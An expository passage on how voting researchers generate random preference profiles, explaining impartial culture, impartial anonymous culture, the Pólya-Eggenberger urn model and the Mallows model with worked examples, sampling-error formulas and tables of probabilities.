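# Random preference profiles in voting simulations: impartial culture, the Mallows model and Euclidean models

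## What a random voting profile is and what it is used for

A random voting profile is a set of voters' rankings that a computer generates at random, in place of ballots from a real election. Researchers in voting theory and computational social choice (the branch of computer science that studies collective decisions) generate thousands or millions of these profiles to compare voting rules. They measure how often two rules elect different winners, how often a rule fails to elect a candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head, or how often a group of voters could gain by misreporting its preferences. The most widely used methods for generating profiles fall into three families, impartial culture, the Mallows model and Euclidean models, which can give very different answers to the same question.

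### Rankings, profiles and cultures

In an election, each voter orders the candidates from best to worst, without ties. This order is called a ranking. With three candidates A, B and C, there are six possible rankings: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, where ABC means A first, B second and C third. In general, m candidates have m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, so four candidates have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million.

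A profile is the list of all voters' rankings in one election. Three voters who rank three candidates can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different profiles. Most voting rules ignore who cast which ballot, so for most purposes a table of how many voters gave each ranking is enough.

A culture is a probability distribution over profiles, which means it sets how likely each possible profile is. Many papers call it a preference model, and *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) calls it a statistical culture.

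Some cultures need a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The usual choice is the swap distance, also called Kendall tau distance, which is the number of candidate pairs that the two rankings order differently. For example, ABC and CAB both put A above B but order the other two pairs differently, so their swap distance is 2. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Two swaps turn ABC into CAB, first to ACB and then to CAB. From ABC, the rankings ACB and BAC are at distance 1, BCA and CAB at distance 2, and CBA at distance 3. The largest possible distance between two rankings of m candidates is m(m − 1)/2, the total number of pairs, and only exact opposites reach it.

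### One profile under four voting rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a profile of 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABCD |
| 5 | ACBD |
| 7 | BDCA |
| 6 | CBDA |

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. A has 8, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none, so A wins.

The Borda rule gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. B has 7 first places, 9 second places and 5 third places, which makes 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points. C gets 38, A 24 and D 20, so B wins.

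Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which older papers call Hare, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot, until someone holds a majority. IRV removes D first, then C. All six of C's voters rank B above A, so B wins by 13 to 8.

The Coombs rule also removes candidates one at a time, each time the one with the most last places. A is last on 13 ballots and D on 8, so A is removed. Among the remaining three candidates, C now has 11 of the 21 first places and B has 10, so C wins with a majority. The version in the encyclopedia stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first places, but *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) omits that check. Both versions elect C here. In other profiles, a candidate with a majority of first places can also have the most last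 places, in which case the first version elects that candidate and the second removes them.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. In this profile it is C, who beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A is the plurality winner but loses all three of its head-to-head votes by 8 to 13, which makes it the Condorcet loser. The choice between B and C goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Borda's method elects B because it takes the size of each victory into account, and B beats D by 21 to 0 while losing to C by a single vote. Voting theorists still disagree about whether B or C should win.

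Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose that three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a circle, called a majority cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) points out that whether a cycle exists depends only on the voters' rankings, not on the voting rule. With four or more candidates, a cycle can also occur among candidates who all lose to a Condorcet winner, so a simulation has to count profiles with a cycle separately from profiles with no Condorcet winner.

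Many studies score a voting rule by its Condorcet efficiency: among elections that have a Condorcet winner, the share in which the rule elects that candidate. On the 21-voter profile, Coombs elects the Condorcet winner, while plurality, Borda and IRV do not. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, stress that the measure is a conditional probability and that researchers usually derive it from a hypothetical distribution of preferences. A figure such as "Borda has an efficiency of 90%" is therefore incomplete without the culture, the number of candidates and the number of voters.

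### Why researchers simulate

A single profile is enough to prove that a voting rule can fail. The 21-voter example proves that plurality can elect the Condorcet loser, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Much of voting theory consists of similar results, which prove that a rule has or lacks some property. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider lists of such properties valuable, but object that they don't show how often a failure will cause trouble in real elections.

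A voting rule may violate a desirable property only very rarely. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes via Ehrhart Theory, Computer Simulations*, recall the example of TEQ, a voting rule with an unwieldy recursive definition. For more than 20 years nobody knew whether TEQ had several basic desirable properties. A 2011 proof showed that it has none of them, but the counterexamples it proved to exist have about 10¹³⁶ candidates. Computer searches have since produced smaller counterexamples, and experiments found that counterexamples are extremely rare.

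Brandt and colleagues studied rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Some of these rules can elect a Condorcet loser when there is no Condorcet winner, which critics often cite as a major flaw. One such rule is MaxiMin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Across all the cultures they tried, MaxiMin elected a Condorcet loser in at most 2.2% of elections, and it reached that figure only with three voters and four candidates. They concluded that the flaw has no practical relevance. However, they also found that under several cultures the winner often changed when losing candidates dropped out. Existence proofs alone could not have shown this difference in how often the two problems occur.

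Such frequencies can be estimated by exact calculation, from real ballots or by simulation. Exact calculation gives the most reliable numbers, but it quickly becomes impossible. Twenty-one voters and four candidates already allow 24²¹ profiles, about 10²⁹, which is too many to check one by one. For some simple cultures, mathematicians can instead describe the paradox by linear inequalities and count the whole-number points that satisfy them. With four candidates, these points lie in 24 dimensions, one for each ranking, and the software that Brandt and colleagues used could not handle more than four. Real ballots are the most direct evidence, but complete rankings from real elections are scarce. Simulation works for any culture from which a computer can draw profiles, and it can handle many more candidates than exact calculation.

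*Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) also combines proofs with simulations. It proves which sets of winners always have certain stability properties in elections with four to seven candidates. The proofs don't give probabilities for those sets, so the paper adds simulations under three models.

### The simulation loop and its error

Almost every study in this field runs the same loop:

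1. Fix a culture, a number of candidates m and a number of voters n.
2. Draw one profile from the culture.
3. Apply the voting rule, and record whether the event of interest occurred.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N profiles, and divide the number of occurrences by N.

To estimate the Condorcet efficiency of plurality, for example, the program counts the profiles that have a Condorcet winner and the profiles in which plurality elects that winner. It then divides the second count by the first.

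Software can carry out step 2 with one short command. For example, the *Generate Profiles* functions in the Python package pref_voting can return a random profile of three candidates and five voters. They use impartial culture unless the user names another model.

The result of the loop is an estimate, and a second run would give a slightly different one. Each draw is a yes-or-no trial in which the event occurs with some true probability p. One such trial has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent trials has that variance divided by N. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p, is the square root:

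standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

In practice p is unknown, so researchers use the estimate instead. For p = 0.088 and N = 10,000 the formula gives √(0.088 × 0.912 / 10,000), or about 0.003. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a study with this result could report a frequency between roughly 8.2% and 9.4%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many draws, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

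N is the number of profiles and n is the number of voters. Increasing N makes the estimate more precise, but increasing n changes which p is being estimated, because an election with 1,001 voters may have a different p from an election with 11. For Condorcet efficiency, only the profiles with a Condorcet winner count towards N. Of the real elections in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% had one. At that rate, 10,000 draws would leave 8,600 for the estimate.

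Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more draws. Under one of the cultures in the 2016 study, the probability that MaxiMin elects a Condorcet loser among four candidates falls to about 0.06% as the electorate grows. Ten thousand draws would contain about six such elections, and the standard error would be around 40% of the estimate. Brandt and colleagues used 100,000 or 1,000,000 draws for each setting and computed 99% confidence intervals by the Clopper-Pearson method. This method still works when the event never occurs in the sample, whereas the simple formula wrongly gives an error of zero. For no occurrences in 100,000 draws, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from zero to about 0.005%.

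Precise estimates can take a lot of computing. In *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) estimated how often a voter would get a better result by not voting. They put the total running time of their simulations at thirty years on a single processor.

The standard error measures only sampling error, or how close the estimate is to the true frequency under the chosen culture. It does not measure how well that culture represents real voters. Regenwetter and colleagues cite estimates of around 8% for majority cycles among three candidates under impartial culture, while studies of real voters' preferences over major candidates and parties had found almost none. A million draws would fix the impartial-culture frequency to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but they would not show how often cycles occur in national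 elections. Agreement between a simulation and an exact calculation also does not show that the culture is realistic. In the 2016 study the two matched almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the program was correct, but both relied on the same assumption about voters.

### The three families of models

Boehmer and colleagues collected 163 papers with numerical experiments on elections from three large artificial intelligence conferences, most of them published from 2010 to 2023. Of the papers that used rankings, 54.6% used impartial culture, 28.5% the Mallows model and 20% a Euclidean model, and some used more than one.

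Under impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with all m! rankings of the m candidates equally likely. The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the greater their swap distance from it. A Euclidean model places voters and candidates as points in a space, often a line or a square, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Political scientists usually call Euclidean models spatial models. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978) made early use of them to compare voting rules in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, going beyond impartial culture to study how politically interesting differences between electorates affect each rule's performance.

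## Impartial culture and the urn model

### One random shuffle per voter

To draw a profile from impartial culture (IC), a program shuffles the list of candidates once for each voter. The shuffles are fair and independent, so with m candidates and n voters, every profile has probability (1/m!)ⁿ. The *Impartial Cultures* documentation page for prefsampling, a Python package that Boehmer and colleagues released, describes this procedure.

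The model goes back to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who wanted to know whether majority cycles are exceptional. Records of real assemblies offered only isolated examples and didn't show how often cycles occur, so Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, counted all the possible cases. He found a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles of three voters and three options. A footnote describes an equivalent game with a die, in which each throw decides one voter's ranking. Guilbaud presented the equal weighting as a convention that made counting possible, not as a finding about voters. According to Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, English-speaking authors cited the 83-page article mainly for one formula, the limit of the cycle probability as the number of voters grows.

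### Random utilities give the same rankings

Some simulations require a measure of how much each voter likes each candidate, called a utility, for example to find the candidate with the highest total utility. The simplest method is to draw every utility independently from the same continuous distribution. Each voter then ranks the candidates from highest utility to lowest. Older papers call this model a random society. Merrill (1984) used it alongside spatial models to compare seven electoral systems in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*.

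A random society produces rankings with the same distribution as impartial culture. Suppose a voter's utilities for A, B and C are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and exchanging the candidates' labels changes no probability, so each of the six orders has probability 1/6. The same argument gives 1/m! for m candidates.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. elsim, a Python library for election simulations, generates impartial-culture ballots by drawing utilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and sorting them. Green-Armytage and colleagues take three draws from a normal distribution for each voter. Both methods produce the same distribution of rankings, but results that depend on the utilities themselves may differ.

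Impartial culture also allows some correlation between a voter's utilities. *Optimal Voting* (2026) distinguishes independent, identically distributed utilities from a weaker assumption, under which each voter draws all their utilities together from a distribution that treats all candidates alike, and notes that these utilities can be correlated. For instance, a generous voter might add the same bonus to every candidate's utility, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Exchanging the candidates' labels does not change the distribution, so the rankings still follow impartial culture as long as ties have probability zero.

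The equivalence fails when the distribution treats candidates differently. *Probabilistic Models of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation* (2024) describes two ways to do this: giving some candidates higher ratings on average, or linking the ratings of candidates whom voters see as similar or opposed. Real elections have both features. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) names the assumption of independent, identically distributed utilities as its main limitation, because some candidates are inherently stronger and an American voter whose favourite is a Republican will probably prefer another Republican to a Democrat.

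### Why large elections become near-ties

Under impartial culture no candidate has an advantage. With n voters and m candidates, each candidate receives on average n/m first places, n/m last places and half the votes in every head-to-head contest. Chance alone decides the winner of a simulated election, and in a large electorate the margins are small relative to the number of voters.

The head-to-head margin between A and B is the number of voters who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Each voter adds +1 or −1 to it with equal probability. Each contribution has mean 0 and variance 1, so with n independent voters the margin has mean 0 and variance n. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the margin, is √n. This is about 10 votes among 101 voters, 100 among 10,001 and 1,000 among 1,000,001. As a share of the electorate, the typical margin falls from 10% to 1%, then 0.1%.

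Under impartial culture, candidates in a large electorate also receive nearly equal shares of first places. With three candidates and a million voters, the standard deviation of each candidate's share is about 0.05 percentage points, so all three finish very close to 33.3%. Green-Armytage and colleagues object that real plurality elections look nothing like this. The near-tie can also affect conclusions about strategy. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) points out that when voters may support several candidates, a voter in a large impartial-culture election does best by voting for every candidate they like more than average. The candidates are almost equally popular, so the voter has no front-runners to focus on.

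If the culture favored one candidate even slightly, the near-ties would disappear in large electorates. If each voter preferred A to B with probability 51%, A's expected margin would be 2% of the electorate. That is 2 votes among 101 voters, well within the random variation of about 10, but 20,000 votes among 1,000,001 voters, twenty times the random variation. In the larger electorate, A would practically always win.

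Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, call any culture in which every pair of candidates is tied a culture of indifference. Impartial culture is one example. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, give another, in which half the voters on average have the ranking ABC and half have CBA. Every pair is tied in expectation, but B always comes second. Under impartial culture, every candidate is also equally likely to take every position.

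Impartial culture has no parameters besides the numbers of candidates and voters, so researchers cannot adjust how alike the voters are. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) adds a dispersion parameter, θ, in a model called Perturbed Culture. Each voter receives one fixed ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. With three candidates and θ = 0.1, the fixed ranking ABC has probability 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 25%, and each of the other five has 15%. A voter then prefers A to B with probability 55%. With n voters, A's expected margin over B is θn, which exceeds the random variation of about √n once n is above 1/θ², or 100 in this example.

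### Impartial anonymous culture

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every possible table of vote counts equally likely, whereas impartial culture makes every list of individual votes equally likely. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) credits IAC to work from the 1970s by Kuga and Nagatani and by Gehrlein and Fishburn.

An example with two voters and three candidates shows how impartial culture differs from impartial anonymous culture. There are 6 × 6 = 36 lists of votes but only 21 tables of how many voters hold each ranking. The voters agree in 6 of the tables and differ in the other 15. Each table in which they differ arises from two lists, because either voter could hold either ranking, while each table in which they agree arises from only one. Impartial culture makes every list equally likely, so the voters agree with probability 6/36, or about 17%. Impartial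 anonymous culture makes every table equally likely, so the probability is 6/21, or about 29%.

For m candidates and n voters, the number of tables is the binomial coefficient C(n + m! − 1, m! − 1). With 21 voters and three candidates, there are 65,780 tables and about 2 × 10¹⁶ lists of votes.

A further version, impartial anonymous and neutral culture (IANC), also ignores the candidates' names. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil, in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*, introduced it because most voting rules treat both voters and candidates equally. For such a rule, two profiles that differ only in names are the same problem. The 21 tables then reduce to five patterns, each with probability 1/5:

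| If one voter has ABC, the other has | IC | IAC | IANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (same ranking) | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/5 |
| BAC (top two exchanged) | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| ACB (bottom two exchanged) | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| CBA (opposite ranking) | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| BCA or CAB | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/5 |

Eğecioğlu and Giritligil argue that voters' preferences must be at least as dependent on each other under IANC as under IAC. Nevertheless, the table shows that two voters agree less often under IANC. IANC is also harder to sample. With five candidates and 30 voters, there are already about 2 × 10²⁹ patterns, so Eğecioğlu and Giritligil use the Dixon-Wilf algorithm to draw one uniformly without listing them all.

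### How the urn model works

The urn model makes a ranking more likely to appear again once a voter has drawn it. Its full name, the Pólya-Eggenberger urn model, refers to the mathematicians who described the process in 1923. Berg (1985), in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, applied it to voting paradoxes. The contagion parameter α, which can be zero or any positive number, sets the strength of the effect:

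1. Put one slip of paper for each of the m! possible rankings into an urn.
2. Draw a slip at random and give its ranking to the next voter.
3. Return the slip, together with α·m! extra copies of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n voters have a ranking.

Each election starts with a new urn. If α = 0, step 3 adds nothing and the model is impartial culture. If α = 1/m!, step 3 adds one copy and the model is impartial anonymous culture (IAC). With three candidates, the IAC urn holds seven slips after the first draw, and two of them carry the first voter's ranking, so the second voter repeats it with probability 2/7, as in the table above. Green-Armytage and colleagues draw their IAC elections this way.

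In general, the urn holds m! original slips and α·m! extra copies when the second voter draws. The second voter picks one of the copies with probability α/(1 + α), and so repeats the first vote. Otherwise the voter picks an original slip, which matches the first vote one time in m!. Together these give:

probability that the second vote repeats the first = (α + 1/m!) / (1 + α)

At α = 1, this is 7/12 (58%) with three candidates and almost exactly 1/2 with ten. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) gives the figure as 1/2.

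Later voters have more votes to copy. Voter number i draws one of the original slips with probability 1/(1 + (i − 1)α), and otherwise repeats an earlier vote. At α = 0.05, voter 21 is as likely to copy as to draw afresh. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) adds up these probabilities to bound the expected number of different rankings in an election. The bound is close to the true value when there are far more possible rankings than voters. For 100 voters and ten candidates, the urn model gives the following values:

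| α | Second vote repeats the first | Expected number of different rankings | Typical head-to-head margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost never | 100 | 10% of voters |
| 0.05 | 5% | 36 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 24 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 16 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8 | 58% |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 71% |

A larger α therefore produces fewer and bigger clusters of identical votes.

The votes are no longer independent, because each draw changes the urn for later voters. *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) interprets the process as social influence, in which each new voter imitates an existing one. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) explains that the order of the votes does not affect an election's probability, so the first voter has no special status in the finished profile. If step 3 adds a copies and there are three candidates, the sequence ABC, ABC, BAC has probability 1/6 ×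 (1 + a)/(6 + a) × 1/(6 + 2a). The sequence ABC, BAC, ABC has the same probability, because only the order of the numerators changes. Each voter considered alone is still equally likely to have any of the m! rankings, so the model favours no candidate over many elections.

Within one election, copying can give a candidate a large lead. Any two voters' preferences between A and B have a correlation of α/(1 + α), the probability that the second voter copies the first. This correlation raises the variance of the margin between A and B from n to n + n(n − 1)α/(1 + α). As the electorate grows, the typical margin approaches a share √(α/(1 + α)) of all voters, whereas under impartial culture that share shrinks towards zero.

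Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) is the urn model with α = 1/m!, so by the same formula its typical margin in a very large electorate is 1/√(m! + 1) of the voters. That is 38% with three candidates, 9% with five and 0.05% with ten. This fits Boehmer and colleagues' judgement that IAC is very similar to impartial culture unless there are very few candidates.

In the urn model, a voter either copies an earlier voter's whole ranking or draws a new one at random. A new draw is as likely to be the exact reverse of the most common ranking as any particular ranking one swap away from it. The clusters in an urn election are therefore unrelated to each other, whereas real voters who disagree often still rank some of the candidates in the same order.

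### Two meanings of the urn parameter

Older papers, and some recent ones, define the urn parameter as the number of extra copies, without dividing it by m!. On this scale, impartial culture is still 0, but impartial anonymous culture is 1. Boehmer and colleagues trace the normalised version to McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, whose *Exploratory analysis of similarities between common voting rules* (2004) examined how the relationships between rules change as voters become more alike.

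Confusing the two scales can greatly change how often simulated voters share the same ranking. The prefsampling page describes impartial anonymous culture as an urn with "alpha = 1", which is correct only on the older scale. With three candidates, α = 1 on that scale adds one extra copy of the first vote, so the second voter repeats it with probability 29%. On the normalised scale, α = 1 adds six copies and raises the probability to 58%.

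The effect of a fixed number of copies also depends on the number of candidates. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) includes an urn model with ten extra copies, which corresponds to a normalised α of 1.67 with three candidates and 0.083 with five. With ten candidates it would be about 0.000003, practically the same as impartial culture. Even on the normalised scale, researchers disagree about reasonable values. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) set α to 0.05 because the much higher values in earlier work seemed to make the votes too strongly correlated.

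### Impartial culture as a baseline

Hardly anyone defends impartial culture as a description of voters. Tsetlin and colleagues complain that textbooks still repeat conclusions drawn from it, although researchers widely acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Gehrlein and Lepelley reply that nobody ever claimed it was realistic. They call its failure to fit real ballots "extraordinarily unsurprising" and defend it as a tool for other purposes.

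Impartial culture is useful for comparing studies. Boehmer and colleagues point out that it has no parameters, so every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution. Two papers that use an urn or a Mallows model may have chosen different parameter values, and their results could differ for that reason alone. Guilbaud had earlier used impartial culture as a point of reference. He wrote that if cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten over a long series of observations, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause in the groups concerned.

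Gehrlein and Lepelley also value impartial culture as an unfavourable test, because its near-ties make majority cycles unusually likely. If a paradox involving cyclic majorities is rare even under impartial culture, it should be rarer still in practice. Tsetlin and colleagues proved part of this for three candidates. As the electorate grows without limit, no culture produces more cycles than impartial culture, unless the culture's own majority preferences already form a cycle. The proof doesn't extend to electorates of a fixed size, for which they construct a culture with more cycles. It also covers only cycles, so researchers studying other kinds of failure can't assume that impartial culture is the worst case.

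Researchers can also use these models to isolate one cause at a time. Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) both treat all candidates alike, but only IAC makes votes depend on each other. Gehrlein and Lepelley therefore attribute the lower frequency of cycles under IAC to this dependence.

None of these arguments supports using impartial culture alone to predict real elections. Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a common yardstick but strongly encourage researchers to add other models. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), for example, combines IC and IAC with several spatial models. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* starts with impartial culture, then repeats a five-candidate simulation under IAC, the urn model and a Mallows model. The main patterns remain under all three.

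## The Mallows model: rankings scattered around a central one

In the Mallows model, each voter independently draws a ranking that tends to be close to a central ranking. A dispersion parameter φ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the probability falls as the swap distance from the central ranking grows. The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957. It has a centre and a spread, like the bell curve, and according to *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024), some researchers call it the normal distribution for rankings.

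### The formula

Each additional swap multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. If a ranking is at swap distance d from the central ranking, then

probability of the ranking = φᵈ / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of φᵈ over all m! rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This sum equals a short product:

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹)

For example, take three candidates, the central ranking ABC and φ = 0.5. The constant is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, which gives these probabilities:

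| Ranking | Swap distance from ABC | φᵈ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| ACB, BAC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 each |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 each |
| CBA | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

As fractions, the probabilities are 8/21, 4/21, 2/21 and 1/21. A voter is four times as likely to have ACB, which is one swap from the central ranking, as CBA, which is the central ranking reversed. Perturbed Culture, which mixes one fixed ranking with random ones, makes ACB and CBA equally likely.

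### Voters who perceive a true ranking with error

Mallows explained the model with a judge who compares candidates two at a time, a process described in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014). The central ranking is the correct answer, and the judge gets each comparison wrong with the same probability p, which is below 1/2. If the comparisons contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards them all and starts again. Otherwise, the judge reports the ranking they form.

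A ranking at swap distance d requires d wrong comparisons and M − d right ones, where M = m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Its probability is therefore proportional to pᵈ(1 − p)^(M − d). Dividing by (1 − p)^M, which is the same for every ranking, leaves (p/(1 − p))ᵈ. This is the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p). If a judge errs one time in three, φ = 0.5.

Condorcet described voters this way in 1785. He assumed policies have an objective order, from most to least beneficial to society, and asked which order is most likely to be correct given the votes. Under the Mallows model, a profile of n votes has probability φᴰ/Zⁿ, where D is the sum of the votes' swap distances from the central ranking. Since φ is below 1, the central ranking that makes the profile most probable is the one with the smallest D. Voting theorists call it the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet proved the result for three alternatives,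 and the economist H. Peyton Young later extended it to any number.

For the 21-voter profile for which four rules elect four different winners, the Kemeny ranking is CBDA, which has the Condorcet winner C at the top and D = 41. BCDA, which has the Borda winner B at the top, has D = 42. If φ = 0.5, the profile is only twice as probable under CBDA as under BCDA.

This interpretation suits some votes better than others. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues, 2025) links the model to epistemic democracy, a field that treats votes as noisy evidence about a hidden truth. The parameter then measures the voters' skill. Lu and Boutilier consider a correct ranking plausible for web pages about the symptoms of a disease, but entirely inappropriate for a group of friends choosing a restaurant, whose tastes really do differ. A simulation can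 use the model without assuming that a correct ranking exists, in which case the central ranking is the most common opinion in the group.

### Drawing a ranking by repeated insertion

A computer program could follow the judge's procedure, but it would discard too many attempts. With φ = 0.5, the comparisons form a ranking in 78% of attempts with three candidates and 17% with five. With ten candidates, only about one attempt in 280,000 succeeds. A program could instead list every ranking with its probability and pick one, but 20 candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings.

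Repeated insertion avoids both problems. Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004) introduced it in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings*, for research on approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) describes it as the standard way to sample from a Mallows model. The program builds each voter's ranking as follows:

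1. Start a list with the top candidate of the central ranking.
2. Take the next candidate in the central ranking and add them to the bottom of the list.
3. Move this candidate up past k of the candidates already there, where k is random and has probability proportional to φᵏ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains every candidate.

When candidate number i joins the list, k can be any whole number from 0 to i − 1, so each value has probability φᵏ/(1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹).

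With the central ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, the list starts with A. B stays below A with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 and moves above A with probability 1/3. The three possible places for C have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. C therefore goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and first with probability 1/7. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gives all six rankings:

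| | C last (4/7) | C in the middle (2/7) | C first (1/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B below A (2/3) | ABC: 8/21 | ACB: 4/21 | CAB: 2/21 |
| B above A (1/3) | BAC: 4/21 | BCA: 2/21 | CBA: 1/21 |

This method gives the same probabilities as the formula. Each time an inserted candidate moves up past another, one more pair is ordered differently from the central ranking, and later insertions never change that pair's order. The total number of upward moves is therefore the swap distance d, so the powers of φ multiply to φᵈ. The denominators multiply to Z, which also proves the product formula for Z.

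Generating a ranking of ten candidates takes only nine random choices, each among at most ten places. Lu and Boutilier describe a version that starts at the bottom of the list and flips a biased coin at each place to decide whether the candidate stops there. The average number of flips per candidate is below 1/(1 − φ), which is two at φ = 0.5 and ten at φ = 0.9. The running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, unless φ is close to 1.

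The prefsampling package uses repeated insertion and calculates the insertion probabilities once for all voters. Its developers checked the program by comparing the frequencies of the rankings it drew with the probabilities given by the formula, at φ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. By default, the central ranking lists the candidates in numerical order, so candidate 0 is the favourite in every simulated election. This makes no difference to a voting rule that treats all candidates alike. It can bias the results if the program breaks ties in favour of the lowest number, because the ties then also go to the stronger candidate. Users can choose to draw the central ranking at random instead.

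### How often two candidates keep their order

Head-to-head results depend on how often voters agree with the central ranking about a pair of candidates. If A is directly above B in the central ranking, a voter prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + φ). For candidates further apart, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, give a formula that they credit to Mallows. If one candidate is k places above another in the central ranking, a voter keeps them in that order with probability

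(k + 1)/(1 − φᵏ⁺¹) − k/(1 − φᵏ)

In the central ranking ABC, A is two places above C. With φ = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 3/0.875 − 2/0.75 = 0.762 that a voter ranks A above C. The table of six rankings gives the same value, since A is above C in ABC, ACB and BAC, whose probabilities add up to 16/21.

| Places apart in the central ranking | Same order at φ = 0.5 | Same order at φ = 0.9 |
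|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 59.6% |
| 9 | 99.2% | 66.1% |

The formula does not include the total number of candidates. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy explain that raising this number with φ fixed amounts to adding candidates at the end of the central ranking, which does not affect the order of the others.

*Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) warns against confusing these percentages with the judge's accuracy in a single comparison. At φ = 0.5, the judge compares A with C correctly two times in three, but 76% of the final rankings have A above C. The two figures differ because circular attempts are discarded. The circle A over B, B over C, C over A contains one error, while the opposite circle contains two, so the judge produces the first twice as often. Discarding the circles therefore removes more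 wrong comparisons of A and C than correct ones. For neighbours in the central ranking, the judge's accuracy and the final percentage are equal.

### From unanimity to impartial culture

With three candidates and the central ranking ABC, different values of φ have the following effects:

| φ | ABC | ACB and BAC, each | BCA and CAB, each | CBA | A in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
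| 0.5 | 38.1% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| 0.9 | 19.4% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

At φ = 0 every voter has the central ranking. At φ = 1 the swap distance no longer matters, so the model is impartial culture.

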